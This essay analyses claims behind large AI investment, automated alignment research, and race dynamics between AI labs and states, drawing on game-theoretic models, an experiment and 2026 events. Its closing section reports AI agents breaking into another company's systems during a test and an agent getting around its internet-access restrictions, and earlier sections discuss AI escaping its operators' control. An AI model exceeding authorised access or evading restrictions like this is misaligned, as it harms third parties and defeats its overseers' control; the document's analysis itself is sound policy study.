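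Altman's first claim, that intelligence grows with the logarithm of resources, is a reason for caution. With logarithms to base ten, each further unit of intelligence takes ten times the resources, so a developer that has spent $1 billion must spend $10 billion for the next unit and $100 billion for the one after. The return on a dollar doubles at every step if each unit makes AI twenty times as valuable, but halves if each makes it only five times as valuable. The case for exponential investment therefore depends on the third claim, about how fast value rises with intelligence. Altman gives no figures for this claim, and it concerns the value to society, not the part that investors receive.

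In September 2025, Altman argued for more computing by appealing to the kind of goals a long-run planner might have. He wrote in *Abundant Intelligence* that 10 gigawatts of computing might be enough for AI to work out how to cure cancer, or to tutor every student on earth (one gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor). With too little computing, people would have to choose between the two. Nobody wants to make that choice, he wrote, so "let's go build". He wanted a factory that could produce a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week. OpenAI's Stargate building programme set aside $500 billion for 10 gigawatts. At that price, a gigawatt a week would cost about $2.6 trillion a year.

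Altman's argument depends largely on a cancer cure that he describes only as a "maybe," and he gives no estimate of the odds. He treats computing as the scarce input, although a cure might be held up by a lack of tissue samples or trial results. He also compares only two uses of the same computers and doesn't consider what else the money could do for cancer patients or students.

### What spending shows about belief

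As of their first-quarter results, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned a combined $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than the $410 billion of the year before (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, 2026). Two of them have since raised their plans, Amazon to $220 billion (Fortune, *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*, 2026) and Alphabet, Google's parent, to between $195 billion and $205 billion (SiliconANGLE, *Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again*, 2026). Capital spending also includes warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, so the AI part is smaller.

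Revenue has grown quickly too. Merchant's report gives 2024 annual revenue as $3.4 billion for OpenAI and $850 million for Anthropic. OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was approaching $70 billion in September 2026, according to unnamed sources cited in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, 2026). Anthropic's run rate was above $65 billion at the end of July, according to a single source cited in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, 2026). Both of these later figures are uncertain because they extend recent revenue to a full year, and neither measures profit. Even if they were 20% too high, the growth would be extraordinary.

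OpenAI's case to investors has changed with its revenue. In OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), Sarah Friar writes that the company bases its investment decisions on evidence such as growth in users, business commitments, revenue and how fully it uses its computers. She reports more than a billion active users and two million businesses. Cheaper and better models attract customers, whose payments help fund the next models. Investors can find this case persuasive without believing that an AI will devise its own business plan.

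Spending on AI is weak evidence of belief in a pivotal capability, because growing revenue gives sceptics a reason to invest too. Suppose 30 of 100 company boards accept the pivotal-capability argument. With revenue growing fast, 28 of the 30 believers expand, and so do 56 of the 70 sceptics. Believers then run a third of the expanding companies, only slightly more than their 30% share of all companies. Without any revenue, perhaps 15 believers and 3 sceptics would invest, and believers would make up five-sixths of the investors.

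By this reasoning, the money OpenAI raised in 2019 was better evidence of belief than the hundreds of billions in 2026, though still far from proof. Merchant points out that after a decade of very low interest rates, many technology investors were used to backing companies that promised enormous scale but had no sound business plan. He also argues that talk of AGI helped OpenAI recruit researchers, attract money and sell software. OpenAI's leaders could still have believed what they said about AGI, and Merchant accepts that Altman's 2019 answer was sincere.

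Spending would be more informative if companies kept it up while demand was falling, though even then they might be following their competitors or trying to protect an older business such as search.

### Safety: an AI that does alignment research

OpenAI also presents automated research as a way to make AI safe. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, presented a timetable that aimed for a system with the abilities of a research intern by September 2026 and a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had reached the first target. It defines an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

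The safety argument is that an automated AI researcher can also do alignment research. It could help solve alignment, secure important computer systems and build defences against dangerous AI. Fortune (2026) reports that others in the industry share this hope, and that many safety experts fear AI that improves itself.

This use relies on the fourth premise in an unusual way, because the capability itself is supposed to make the transition survivable. But people have to trust the AI's alignment research before alignment is solved, which is much the same problem as Good's reliance on a docile machine to explain how to control it. The way out is to start with systems weak enough for people to check, and use their results to make the next ones trustworthy. OpenAI says it wants human supervision throughout, but concedes that more capable systems can become harder to monitor.

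An AI that speeds up alignment research would also speed up the capabilities research that makes alignment urgent. Suppose that at today's pace, developers are five years from a dangerous system and ten years from knowing how to align it. If automation makes both kinds of research five times as fast, the dangerous system arrives after one year and the alignment method after two. To have the method ready when the system arrives, developers would have to make alignment research ten times as fast as it is today.

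The example also shows why the idea is attractive. Automation would cut the time developers have to hold back the dangerous system from five years to one, and a one-year pause may be much easier to agree on. But the plan then requires a developer who will pause, as well as an AI that does research.

People still seem to provide most of the important ideas, judging by OpenAI's own figures. A second report in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, says that agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the findings, puts the rate at only 29% for building the environments in which OpenAI trains and evaluates models. Safety research also depends on this work. OpenAI's safety researchers credited people with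 all the main ideas behind two recent models, although AI helped carry them out.

The November report also records that documented work on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September, as OpenAI hired people and moved others from elsewhere. That growth is welcome, but it measures human effort and doesn't show that AI is doing alignment research or that safety is catching up.

The September report suggests that when safety measures hold up other work, the computing power this frees doesn't go to safety research unless someone assigns it there. After OpenAI restricted its Astra model in August, the computing given to Astra-class training experiments fell by 59% in a week, and about 85% of what they lost reappeared in experiments on other models.

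OpenAI acknowledges that it does not yet know how to get safely all the way to AI that improves itself, and that it cannot assume safety will keep pace. So it has some evidence that it can build an automated researcher, but almost none that such a system would solve alignment in time.

### National power: three proposals

Governments hear a different argument, that it matters who gets the capability first. In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to race to acquire AGI. It wanted Congress to fund long contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon to give AI supplies its highest priority rating.

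The recommendation depends on every premise of the advantage version. Somebody must be able to build AGI, the lead must last, AGI must produce the kind of military power that Aschenbrenner expects, and the operators must stay in control of it. The American government must also be an acceptable holder. The Commission argued mainly from the danger that China would build AGI first. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected at the time that its report contained little evidence that the Chinese government was racing to do so. If China was not racing, the programme might cause it to start.

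The Manhattan Project is also a poor model for developing AGI. The makers of the atomic bomb knew what they were trying to build, whereas researchers still disagree about what would count as AGI. That project cost roughly $30 billion to $35 billion in today's money, and the four technology companies plan to spend at least twenty times that in 2026 alone, so federal money would add less than the comparison suggests. The government might contribute more through security, building permits and access to electricity.

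A month earlier, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies secure its chip supply, develop powerful AI quickly, and deny or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use its lead to gain military superiority, which he hoped could become a lasting advantage. It would also offer the benefits of AI to a growing group of countries that supported its strategy, until even its adversaries would do better by joining than by competing.

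He combines the advantage version with the benefit version: the coalition first gets ahead, then shares the benefits to win support. He also says more than the Commission does about the holder. He sees no reason to expect AI to favour democracy by itself, so he thinks democracies have to make sure that it does. His best evidence is that companies in the United States and allied countries control several essential steps in making advanced chips, so a coalition really could slow its rivals down. He has much less evidence that the rivals would then accept the offer, or that a coalition with military superiority would keep sharing. (In 2026 he called for the industry to slow down.)

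The case for the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, rests on weaker assumptions. The order directs the Department of Energy to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI models into one platform, and to apply it to problems in fields such as energy, biotechnology and materials. Officials also compare the mission with the Manhattan Project, but it doesn't depend on anyone building AGI or keeping a decisive lead. It mainly depends on AI being useful in many fields, which is the best-supported of the five premises. The department aims to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade, which would require growth of about 7% a year. It will be hard to tell whether the mission succeeds, because economists have no agreed measure of scientific impact.

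Companies also use the national argument. In a 2025 plan for American infrastructure, OpenAI noted that China had 33 nuclear reactors under construction and the United States had none. That gap is a good reason to worry about American construction, but it would support building power stations for factories or electric cars just as well as for AI.

### Can other goals wait?

Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, applied the argument to climate change at a conference on AI and energy in October 2024. He said the world would miss its climate goals anyway, because "we are not organized to do it", and that he would rather bet on AI solving the problem than constrain AI and still have the problem.

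This argument has some merit. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and expected them to use just under 3% in 2030. Holding back AI would therefore save little electricity, while AI might find better batteries or cheaper ways to make steel. But because data centres use so little, their growth doesn't justify failing to clean up the other 97%.

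The remark about organisation also weakens his argument. If countries miss their targets because they can't organise themselves to build power lines and replace boilers, new inventions will help only where they make the organising easier. Cheap solar panels have made it somewhat easier, since people buy them without waiting for a treaty, but someone still has to connect the panels to a grid.

Missing a target is also different from giving up on it, because warming depends on the total amount of carbon dioxide people emit. In 2021, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's best estimate was 0.45°C of warming for every 1,000 billion tonnes. The world emits about 40 billion tonnes a year. If countries delayed their whole programme of cuts by ten years while they waited for AI, they would emit an extra 400 billion tonnes, causing about 0.18°C of extra warming. Even if AI later made the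 cuts easy, it would not reverse that warming unless it also found a cheap way to remove carbon dioxide from the air.

The opportunity cost of an investment is the value of the best alternative given up to make it. For DeepMind in 2010 it was tiny, because the whole company ran on a couple of million dollars. Altman's 10 gigawatts of computing capacity would cost $500 billion, about 70 times the US National Cancer Institute's annual budget of roughly $7 billion. The comparison is a little unfair, because the computers would do many other things and earn revenue, and private investors would not have given the money to cancer research. AI more often competes with other projects for electricity, engineers, public funds and politicians' attention.

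For our planner, the size of the industry weakens the case for joining it. The four companies' planned spending is about $2 billion a day. A foundation that gave $1 billion to general AI development would cover about half a day of that spending, while the same amount could transform research on a neglected tropical disease. A gift of that size might still make a difference in parts of AI that companies neglect, such as some kinds of safety research, but that argument differs from the one Hassabis made in 2010, when almost nobody was funding AGI.

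How long a goal can wait depends on what would be lost in the meantime. A laboratory may lose very little by waiting for better AI to analyse a frozen blood sample, but it can't go back and collect a sample that nobody took. Failures to vaccinate children, protect species or keep a continuous record of the oceans are all hard to make up for later, and a future AI would also need the ocean data.

People can also use the promise of a later solution to excuse neglect for much longer than they intended. Suppose a government hears every year that AI will solve a problem in five years, and every year decides that it can wait that long. After fifteen years, it has waited three times as long as it ever agreed to. Each decision looked reasonable, and the promise never quite failed because its date kept moving. The government could protect itself by setting a date in advance for returning to direct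 work, and by keeping enough people and equipment to do so.

### The comparison with fusion

In *What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?* (2025), Cole Donovan compares the promises made for superintelligence with those made for fusion, where utopia always seems to be one round of investment away. Donovan, who once worked on science policy in the White House and has long supported fusion energy, thinks such promises hurt the technology itself, because money goes to quick wins and leaves the hard engineering problems short of funds. Superintelligence is also at a disadvantage because nobody knows how to measure it, whereas a fusion company can be judged on whether it produces more energy than it uses.

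Without naming Schmidt, Donovan disputes the argument Schmidt had made a year earlier, that there is little reason to use resources on other problems today if AI will solve them tomorrow. He replies that even a superintelligence would need accurate knowledge of the world. Scientists have to keep making new observations to settle conflicts between theory and evidence, so cutting their instruments and staff would give AI less data to work with. AlphaFold's dependence on laboratory data supports his argument.

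He also warns that if superintelligence doesn't arrive on time, society will already have reorganised around it, with dirtier electricity, less money for schools and no proper climate monitoring. He claims too much here, because governments cut such programmes for many reasons and he doesn't show that hopes for AI were the main one.

Defenders of the investment reply that AI, unlike fusion, has already produced useful results. Unfinished AI has more than a billion users and has helped to win a Nobel Prize, whereas a fusion reactor is of no use to a power company until it works. Donovan's remark that language models are bad at mathematics also looks dated after OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, even if some of the results turn out to be wrong. In January 2026 OpenAI's Kevin Weil said that science was entering "a new acceleration phase". The company has also published case studies in which GPT-5 rediscovered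 known results and helped to find new ones.

OpenAI sells the product it is describing, and it warns that it chose these cases as illustrations, not as a systematic sample. They therefore don't show how often the model wasted researchers' time. Still, the defenders are right that the comparison with fusion fails for AI as a whole. The comparison is fairer when applied to the promise of imminent superintelligence, which has yet to produce anything people can check.

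The results so far give little support to the idea that other work can wait. Donovan and Hassabis both want more specialised tools like AlphaFold, and these need scientists who are already working on the problem. The GPT-5 cases also needed experts, because the model sometimes invented references or produced proofs that only looked correct. A university that closed its biology department to pay for computing would lose the people who could catch such errors.

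## How competition for a decisive lead affects safety and conflict

When a company or government hurries to build advanced AI first, rivals that notice have a reason to hurry too, and both sides can end up taking fewer precautions than either wanted. Yet those trying to get ahead often treat their rivals' speed as fixed. Researchers have tried to estimate how much the rivals' reaction matters, mostly with simple models and recently with an experiment.

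### A race between two teams

Much of the later work builds on a model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, which a journal published in 2016. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can finish sooner by skimping on safety. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, set out its rules:

- Each team has a capability c, which is how fast it could build the AI without any precautions.
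- Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1.
- The team with the highest c − s wins, because precautions take time.
- The winner's s is the chance of avoiding disaster. The losers' precautions make no difference.
- A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each loser. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

Enmity (e) measures how bad a team considers a rival's victory compared with a disaster. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

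Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the other team can accept defeat, which is worth (1 − e)s to it. Or it can cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is enough to win and is worth almost s − Δ. Cutting safety pays when

s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which is the same as s > Δ/e

The leader risks losing if it chooses a safety level above Δ/e, where Δ is its lead and e is the enmity. If its lead is at least as large as the enmity, it can take every precaution and still win.

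Suppose the enmity is 0.5 and the lead is 0.2. If the leader takes every precaution, its rival gets 0.5 by losing and nearly 0.8 by cutting safety and winning. The leader therefore has to cut its own safety to 0.4, the level at which the rival no longer gains from a further cut. The chance of disaster is then 60%. Both teams are worse off than if both had stayed fully safe, since the leader now expects 0.4 instead of 1 and the rival expects 0.2 instead of 0.5.

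### More teams, more enmity and more information

The average danger depends on how capability varies between teams. If capability is spread evenly between 0 and a maximum μ, skill usually decides the race when μ is high, and willingness to take risks usually decides it when μ is low. The first two columns of results below come from the formula Bova and colleagues give for teams that know everyone's capability. The last two come from the same game when nobody knows any team's capability, even their own. Each of the n teams then chooses a safety level of μ/(en) or 1, whichever is smaller.

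| Maximum capability μ | Enmity | 2 teams, known | 5 teams, known | 2 teams, unknown | 5 teams, unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 67% | 83% | 50% | 80% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 42% | 67% | 0% | 60% |
| 4 | 1 | 23% | 45% | 0% | 20% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 12% | 27% | 0% | 0% |

Adding teams raises the risk because it shrinks the average gap between the top two, which leaves the leader less room to be careful. Greater enmity between teams also raises the risk because it makes losing to a rival worse.

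Teams may cut safety more when they know where they stand, a result that *Racing to the precipice* describes as surprising. A team that knows it is just behind can cut safety by exactly the amount it needs to win, while a team that doesn't know its position gains only a slightly better chance of winning from a small cut.

Bova and colleagues study a possible remedy, a "windfall clause" in which every firm promises to give away a share of any enormous profits from AI. This makes losing the race less bad for a firm, so in the model it works like a reduction in enmity. If all the firms pledge half the prize to causes they value at 80% of having the money themselves, the risk with two teams in the first row of the table falls from 67% to about 45%. However, a firm with transformative AI might be powerful enough to ignore the courts and keep the money.

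The percentages are only as reliable as the assumptions that each team chooses once and can't respond to what the others do, and that no government monitors the teams.

### The prize and the shared danger

Companies racing to develop frontier AI have two reasons to go too fast. They want to beat the others to a prize, and each bears only part of the danger it creates. In the November 2026 preprint *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan tries to measure how much each reason contributes.

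In Gan's model, three AI laboratories go through a takeoff that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human experts in every field. Each laboratory uses 5% of its computing power for safety research and decides how to divide the rest between making AI more capable and serving customers. Having powerful models in use creates a state risk, and training stronger ones creates a step risk. Safety knowledge builds up over time and reduces both.

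An extra month of delay therefore lowers the risk of catastrophe, at least for most speeds in the model. Gan asks how large that reduction has to be before a laboratory will accept the delay. The answer has three parts:

1. Waiting postpones the rewards, which costs 0.25% a month.
2. A laboratory counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds, so the reduction has to be three times as large before waiting seems worthwhile. This adds 0.5 percentage points.
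3. Waiting lowers its chance of winning the commercial prize, which adds 7.5 points.

A racing laboratory thus demands a reduction of about 8.3% for each month, measured in cumulative hazard (nearly the same as probability when risks are small). A rule that binds all three laboratories would be worth accepting at 0.25%, because nobody loses ground to anyone else and the laboratories together count all the danger. The results are very different:

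| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Prize, but each counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | About 37 months | 33% |
| No prize for speed, but each counts only its share of the danger | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

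Removing the prize first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the total reduction achieved under the common rule. But if the laboratories first start counting all the danger they add, the risk drops to 33%, and removing the prize afterwards accounts for only 39% of the total reduction. The two causes multiply each other, so neither figure is the prize's true share. Gan also reports the average of the two figures, 65%.

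These numbers describe a scenario and don't forecast anything. The 75% and the 18 months are inputs, which Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumed that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability, and then set the strength of the contest to whatever would make them do so. It is not much of a discovery, then, that the contest turns out to be strong. (Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive the algebra and write the code, and says that he checked all of it.)

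If the full-speed risk is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule still lowers the risk to 3.8%, but the contest's average share of the improvement falls to 44%. If the full-speed risk is below about 12%, the laboratories would spend more than half their computing power on capability even without a contest. The median forecasts in surveys of AI researchers are below that level, though they aren't specifically for a full-speed takeoff.

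The common rule is also drastic, since putting only 0.06% of computing power into capability is close to a halt, at least at first. Progress resumes mainly because the model assumes that computing power doubles every six months, which gives the laboratories nearly 3,000 times as much after 69 months. If a real slowdown led companies to buy fewer chips, the takeoff would last even longer. Governments seem more likely to accept the version with a 12-month limit, but it leaves the risk at 47%.

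If only one laboratory slows to the common-rule level, the other two reduce their spending on capability from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. This reduction is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three.

Complete openness does much better. If every laboratory published its capability research immediately, nobody could get ahead and there would be no contest. Each laboratory's work would also advance everybody's AI, so it would take into account all the danger it added. In the model, the laboratories then slow to the common-rule pace on their own. But publishing a few months late or withholding any research restores part of the contest. Publishing would also help foreign competitors, whom the model leaves out. The model covers only the danger of losing control of AI, so it omits the harm other people could do with published methods, such as designing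 weapons.

### Can companies slow down by themselves?

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Adding firms increases the danger because each firm then puts a larger share of its resources into speed. Once there are more than a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

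A firm can have reason to join a dangerous race because it would still suffer if it stayed out and another firm caused a catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe has a 20% chance of happening and means a loss of 10 for each firm, while a safe victory is worth 1 to the winner. Winning the race then has a negative expected value of 0.8 − 2, or −1.2. But if five other firms are racing anyway, staying out is worth −2, while joining with a one-in-six chance of winning is worth about −1.87, provided the extra firm adds little to the danger.

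The two papers differ on how competitors respond when one firm slows down. According to a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the paper's writers work, a firm that convincingly commits to caution should lead its competitors to slow down as well, which can leave them all better off. In Gan's model, the response depends on the prize. With three firms, competitors respond to a small slowdown by slowing too if the prize is worth more than three times what each firm keeps regardless of who wins, and by speeding up if it is worth less. In Gan's main example the prize is worth exactly three times that amount, so the predicted direction of the response to a small slowdown is not very reliable. Only larger slowdowns clearly lead competitors to slow down too.

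Neither model lets firms watch each other and respond over time, but *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) does. In its model, two firms choose their speed from moment to moment while safety research advances at a fixed rate. A disaster can end both firms' profits, but only when the more advanced AI exceeds what safety research can handle.

In an example with invented numbers and a constant level of danger, a firm at full speed adds 20% a year to its own profits and takes 10% a year from its competitor's. Safety research moves half as fast as capability can. If both firms race, profits grow by 10% a year. If both keep to the speed of safety research, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, profits grow by 5% a year and there is no risk. The firms therefore race when the risk from racing is below 5% a year, because the extra growth is worth more to them than avoiding the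 risk.

If its competitor will race regardless, a firm gives up 10% a year by pacing, so it will pace only if the risk is above 10%. When the risk is between 5% and 10%, both firms racing and both firms pacing are stable outcomes, and each firm does what it expects the other to do. In that range, a credible joint announcement might change the outcome without a new law. One way to sustain pacing is for both firms to threaten to race forever if either stops pacing.

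This is encouraging for large dangers but discouraging for moderate ones. A risk just under 5% a year adds up to about 40% over ten years, which a firm would consider low only if it counted nothing but its own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms would find pacing easier if they cared about the harm to society.

Secrecy makes cooperation harder because a firm can use a hidden model to build a larger lead before its competitor finds out and responds. In the example, with future profits discounted at 15% a year and a risk of 5.5%, pacing breaks down if a new model stays hidden for more than about a year. At a risk of 7.5%, pacing continues even if the model stays hidden for up to six years.

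Information therefore helps here, although it increased the danger in the earlier model. Each team in that model chose its safety level once, so it could use information only to decide how much safety to give up. In a continuing contest, a firm can also use information to punish cheating. Real companies face both effects, and publishing who is ahead may do harm unless somebody can also see who is speeding up.

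### What people did in an experiment

All of this assumes that decision-makers respond to incentives as the models predict. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested a version of the race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 paid volunteers online and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them.

Participants played in pairs, each as a company in a technological race. In every round they chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and brought a larger immediate reward. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player who had gone further won 100 points, and tied players won 50 each. A winner who had developed unsafely might suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this rose with the share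 of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

Over nine rounds, the average length, two players who always chose safety would get 59 points each. Two who never chose it would expect about 61 points each in the 10% group, 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group. In the two groups with higher risk, both players would do much better if both stayed safe.

People were still reckless, choosing unsafe development after the first round 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two main predictions before collecting the data, and both failed. They expected people to be more careful with a maximum risk of 90% than with 60%, but found practically no difference. They also expected people's general willingness to take risks, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict unsafe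 choices, but it didn't.

The finding in the title came from looking through the data afterwards, where the clearest pattern was imitation. When the players had been level or nearly level and the participant had just played safe, an unsafe move by the opponent raised the participant's odds of playing unsafe next by 80 to 90%.

The effect of falling behind was less clear, and the evidence is too weak to say that it drives unsafe choices. After a round in which both players had played safe, each step a player was ahead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter in one version of the analysis, which was barely significant (p = 0.048), and by about a fifth in another, which was not significant (p = 0.113). After a player's own unsafe choice, the relationship disappeared or reversed. In a simpler analysis without these distinctions, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly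 more likely to choose unsafely.

The experiment also differs greatly from the situation of a real AI company. The stakes were a few pounds, and the setback hurt only the winner, whereas the catastrophes in the race models hurt everyone. The researchers added the 10% group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group, so the difference in risk may not explain why the groups' results differed. The experiment is decent evidence that people copy a competitor's recklessness, but weak evidence about what a laboratory does when it falls behind.

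### Why a race between states may defeat its own purpose

Governments add armies to the problem. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), argue that the beliefs that make a race attractive also make it extremely dangerous. A government races because it thinks superintelligence will give its owner a decisive military advantage, and because it expects other governments to understand this. If those beliefs are true, three things follow:

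1. Rivals will see the leading project as a threat to their survival, and may attack before it succeeds.
2. An AI able to overpower another country's armed forces may also be able to overpower the people operating it, who will have had little time to make it safe.
3. If they do keep control, those few people will be able to overpower the courts and parliament of their own country.

Supporters of a race can avoid the first conclusion by saying that the advantage would be modest, but that also weakens the reason to race. The second is easier to resist, because someone who thinks alignment is nearly solved can accept that the system would be overwhelmingly powerful and still expect it to obey. The trap therefore applies most strongly to people who think superintelligence is both decisive and hard to control.

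Katzke and Futerman describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. Many people describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Which description fits depends on how each side values the possible outcomes and how racing affects the chance of keeping control. In an invented example, a government values its own controlled superintelligence at 100, a rival's at 20, a shared one at 60 and a catastrophe at 0. The chance of keeping control is 90% if both sides hold back, 70% if only one races and 50% if both do. If both race, each is equally likely to win.

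| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 54 | 14 |
| Race | 70 | 30 |

Racing is better in both columns, so this is a prisoner's dilemma, and both governments end up with 30 when they could have had 54. Suppose instead that a government racing alone has only a 50% chance of keeping control. Racing against a rival that holds back is then worth 50, which is less than 54, so a government that expects its rival to hold back does better by holding back too. If it expects its rival to race, it still does better by racing. This change depends on a single estimate, the danger of racing alone, and the two governments might disagree about it.

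*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a country that races might lose, provoke a war, or help create AI that escapes human control. The first two risks are familiar from older arms races, but the third is new. Racing governments often overlook the risk of losing, even though at most one country can win and it may not be the one that started the race.

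Competition for a decisive lead in AI could lead to war in several ways. Faster automation of weapons could leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, and a country that is losing ground might let machines decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent. AI is also harder to count than missiles, and existing tests measure it poorly, so two governments could each believe they would win. One of them might not know that a cyberattack had already taken control of its computers.

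A mistaken fear of a sudden shift in power could still be dangerous. Even if James Fearon is right that no AI could make a nuclear first strike safe for the attacker, a government that disagreed with him might fire early in a crisis.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy* describes how the threat of sabotage could deter states from bidding for dominance. If one country seems about to build a superintelligence that only it controls, its rivals face either domination or, if that country loses control of the system, catastrophe, so they have good reason to sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and covert interference in training, move on to cyberattacks on power and cooling, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. A government that expects this has little to gain from attempting such a project. Hendrycks and his colleagues call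 this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

In the table above, sabotage would deter racing only if it made racing alone worth less than 54. Sabotage that just put the racer back where it started could not do this, because the racer would lose nothing by trying. If the racer lost data centres and allies in a failed attempt and was left with 20, the rival would need at least a 32% chance of stopping the project. This may be achievable, because data centres are enormous, use as much electricity as cities, and are hard to move.

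Detection is the first difficulty. The signs of an approaching superintelligence are ambiguous, unlike the start of a nuclear war, and a government that waits for clear signs may act too late. Suppose that one large training run in fifty is a real bid for dominance, and that spies recognise 90% of these but wrongly flag 5% of the harmless ones. Only about 27% of their alarms would then be correct. A better algorithm might also leave no visible trace, since it can run in the same building.

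A second risk is escalation. An attack on a data centre in the United States or China is an attack on the territory of a nuclear power, and that country's leaders would have to decide quickly whether it was the start of a larger attack. A country that fears escalation may not carry out the sabotage it threatens, so the threat may not deter a rival that expects it to hold back. The threat also gives every government a reason to hide or fortify its data centres, which would make detection harder.

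Supporters can reply that states will consider sabotage even if nobody proposes it, so it is better to agree beforehand on what would provoke it. That seems right, but the agreement would need inspections and some trust. Governments that could arrange those might also be able to agree directly on the pace of development.

### The best case for racing

A reasonable person could accept most of these dangers and still want their country to race. On this view, somebody will build superintelligence in any case, and the rival government will not stop. A rival victory would be far worse than one's own, because the rival would use the technology to entrench a dictatorship. Only a country with a comfortable lead could slow down near the end to make the system safe. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Aschenbrenner for the standard statement of this view. He thinks an international treaty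 on safety is fanciful, because two governments that understood AI well enough to fear it would also understand what they could gain by winning.

If the rival really will race regardless, racing is the better choice in the table, worth 30 compared with 14 for holding back. Holding back would be better only if a two-sided race left less than a 23% chance of keeping control, or if a rival's controlled superintelligence were worth more than about 56 out of 100. People who consider loss of control nearly certain accept the first condition, but few people who want a race accept either.

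A developer can use a lead to improve safety. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the winner is fully safe when its lead is large enough. But this depends on the gap between competitors, which may not widen even if both sides double their efforts. The leader also has to use its lead for safety when the time comes, while officials and investors urge it not to.

Much of the argument therefore depends on whether the rival would race. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence, so the worry that an American programme could start such a race still applies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum go further, arguing that racing is in nobody's interest because cooperation, perhaps with some carefully designed deterrence, would bring most of the same benefits at much lower risk. That is too confident, because nobody has yet shown that either side can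 verify what the other is doing. The best use of the time before a race becomes unavoidable is therefore to find out whether verification can work.

A government can also prepare for a race without starting one, by protecting its models from theft or securing its supply of chips. These measures keep a lead and speed up the rival less than a crash programme would. They still carry a risk, because a rival may see export controls as the first move in a race.

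### Pauses and promises in 2026

Some leading companies slowed down in 2026, at least briefly. In July, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* adds that the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

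OpenAI stopped again in September, after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. The company said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

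These pauses suggest that competition does not always keep a company from stopping. They fit Fudenberg and Koh's result that firms hold back when the danger to themselves is large enough, since an AI that attacks other companies is an immediate problem for its developer. They are weaker evidence that companies would slow down over a danger that is distant or mostly threatens other people. Each company was responding to its own incidents, and outsiders cannot easily check how much work continued.

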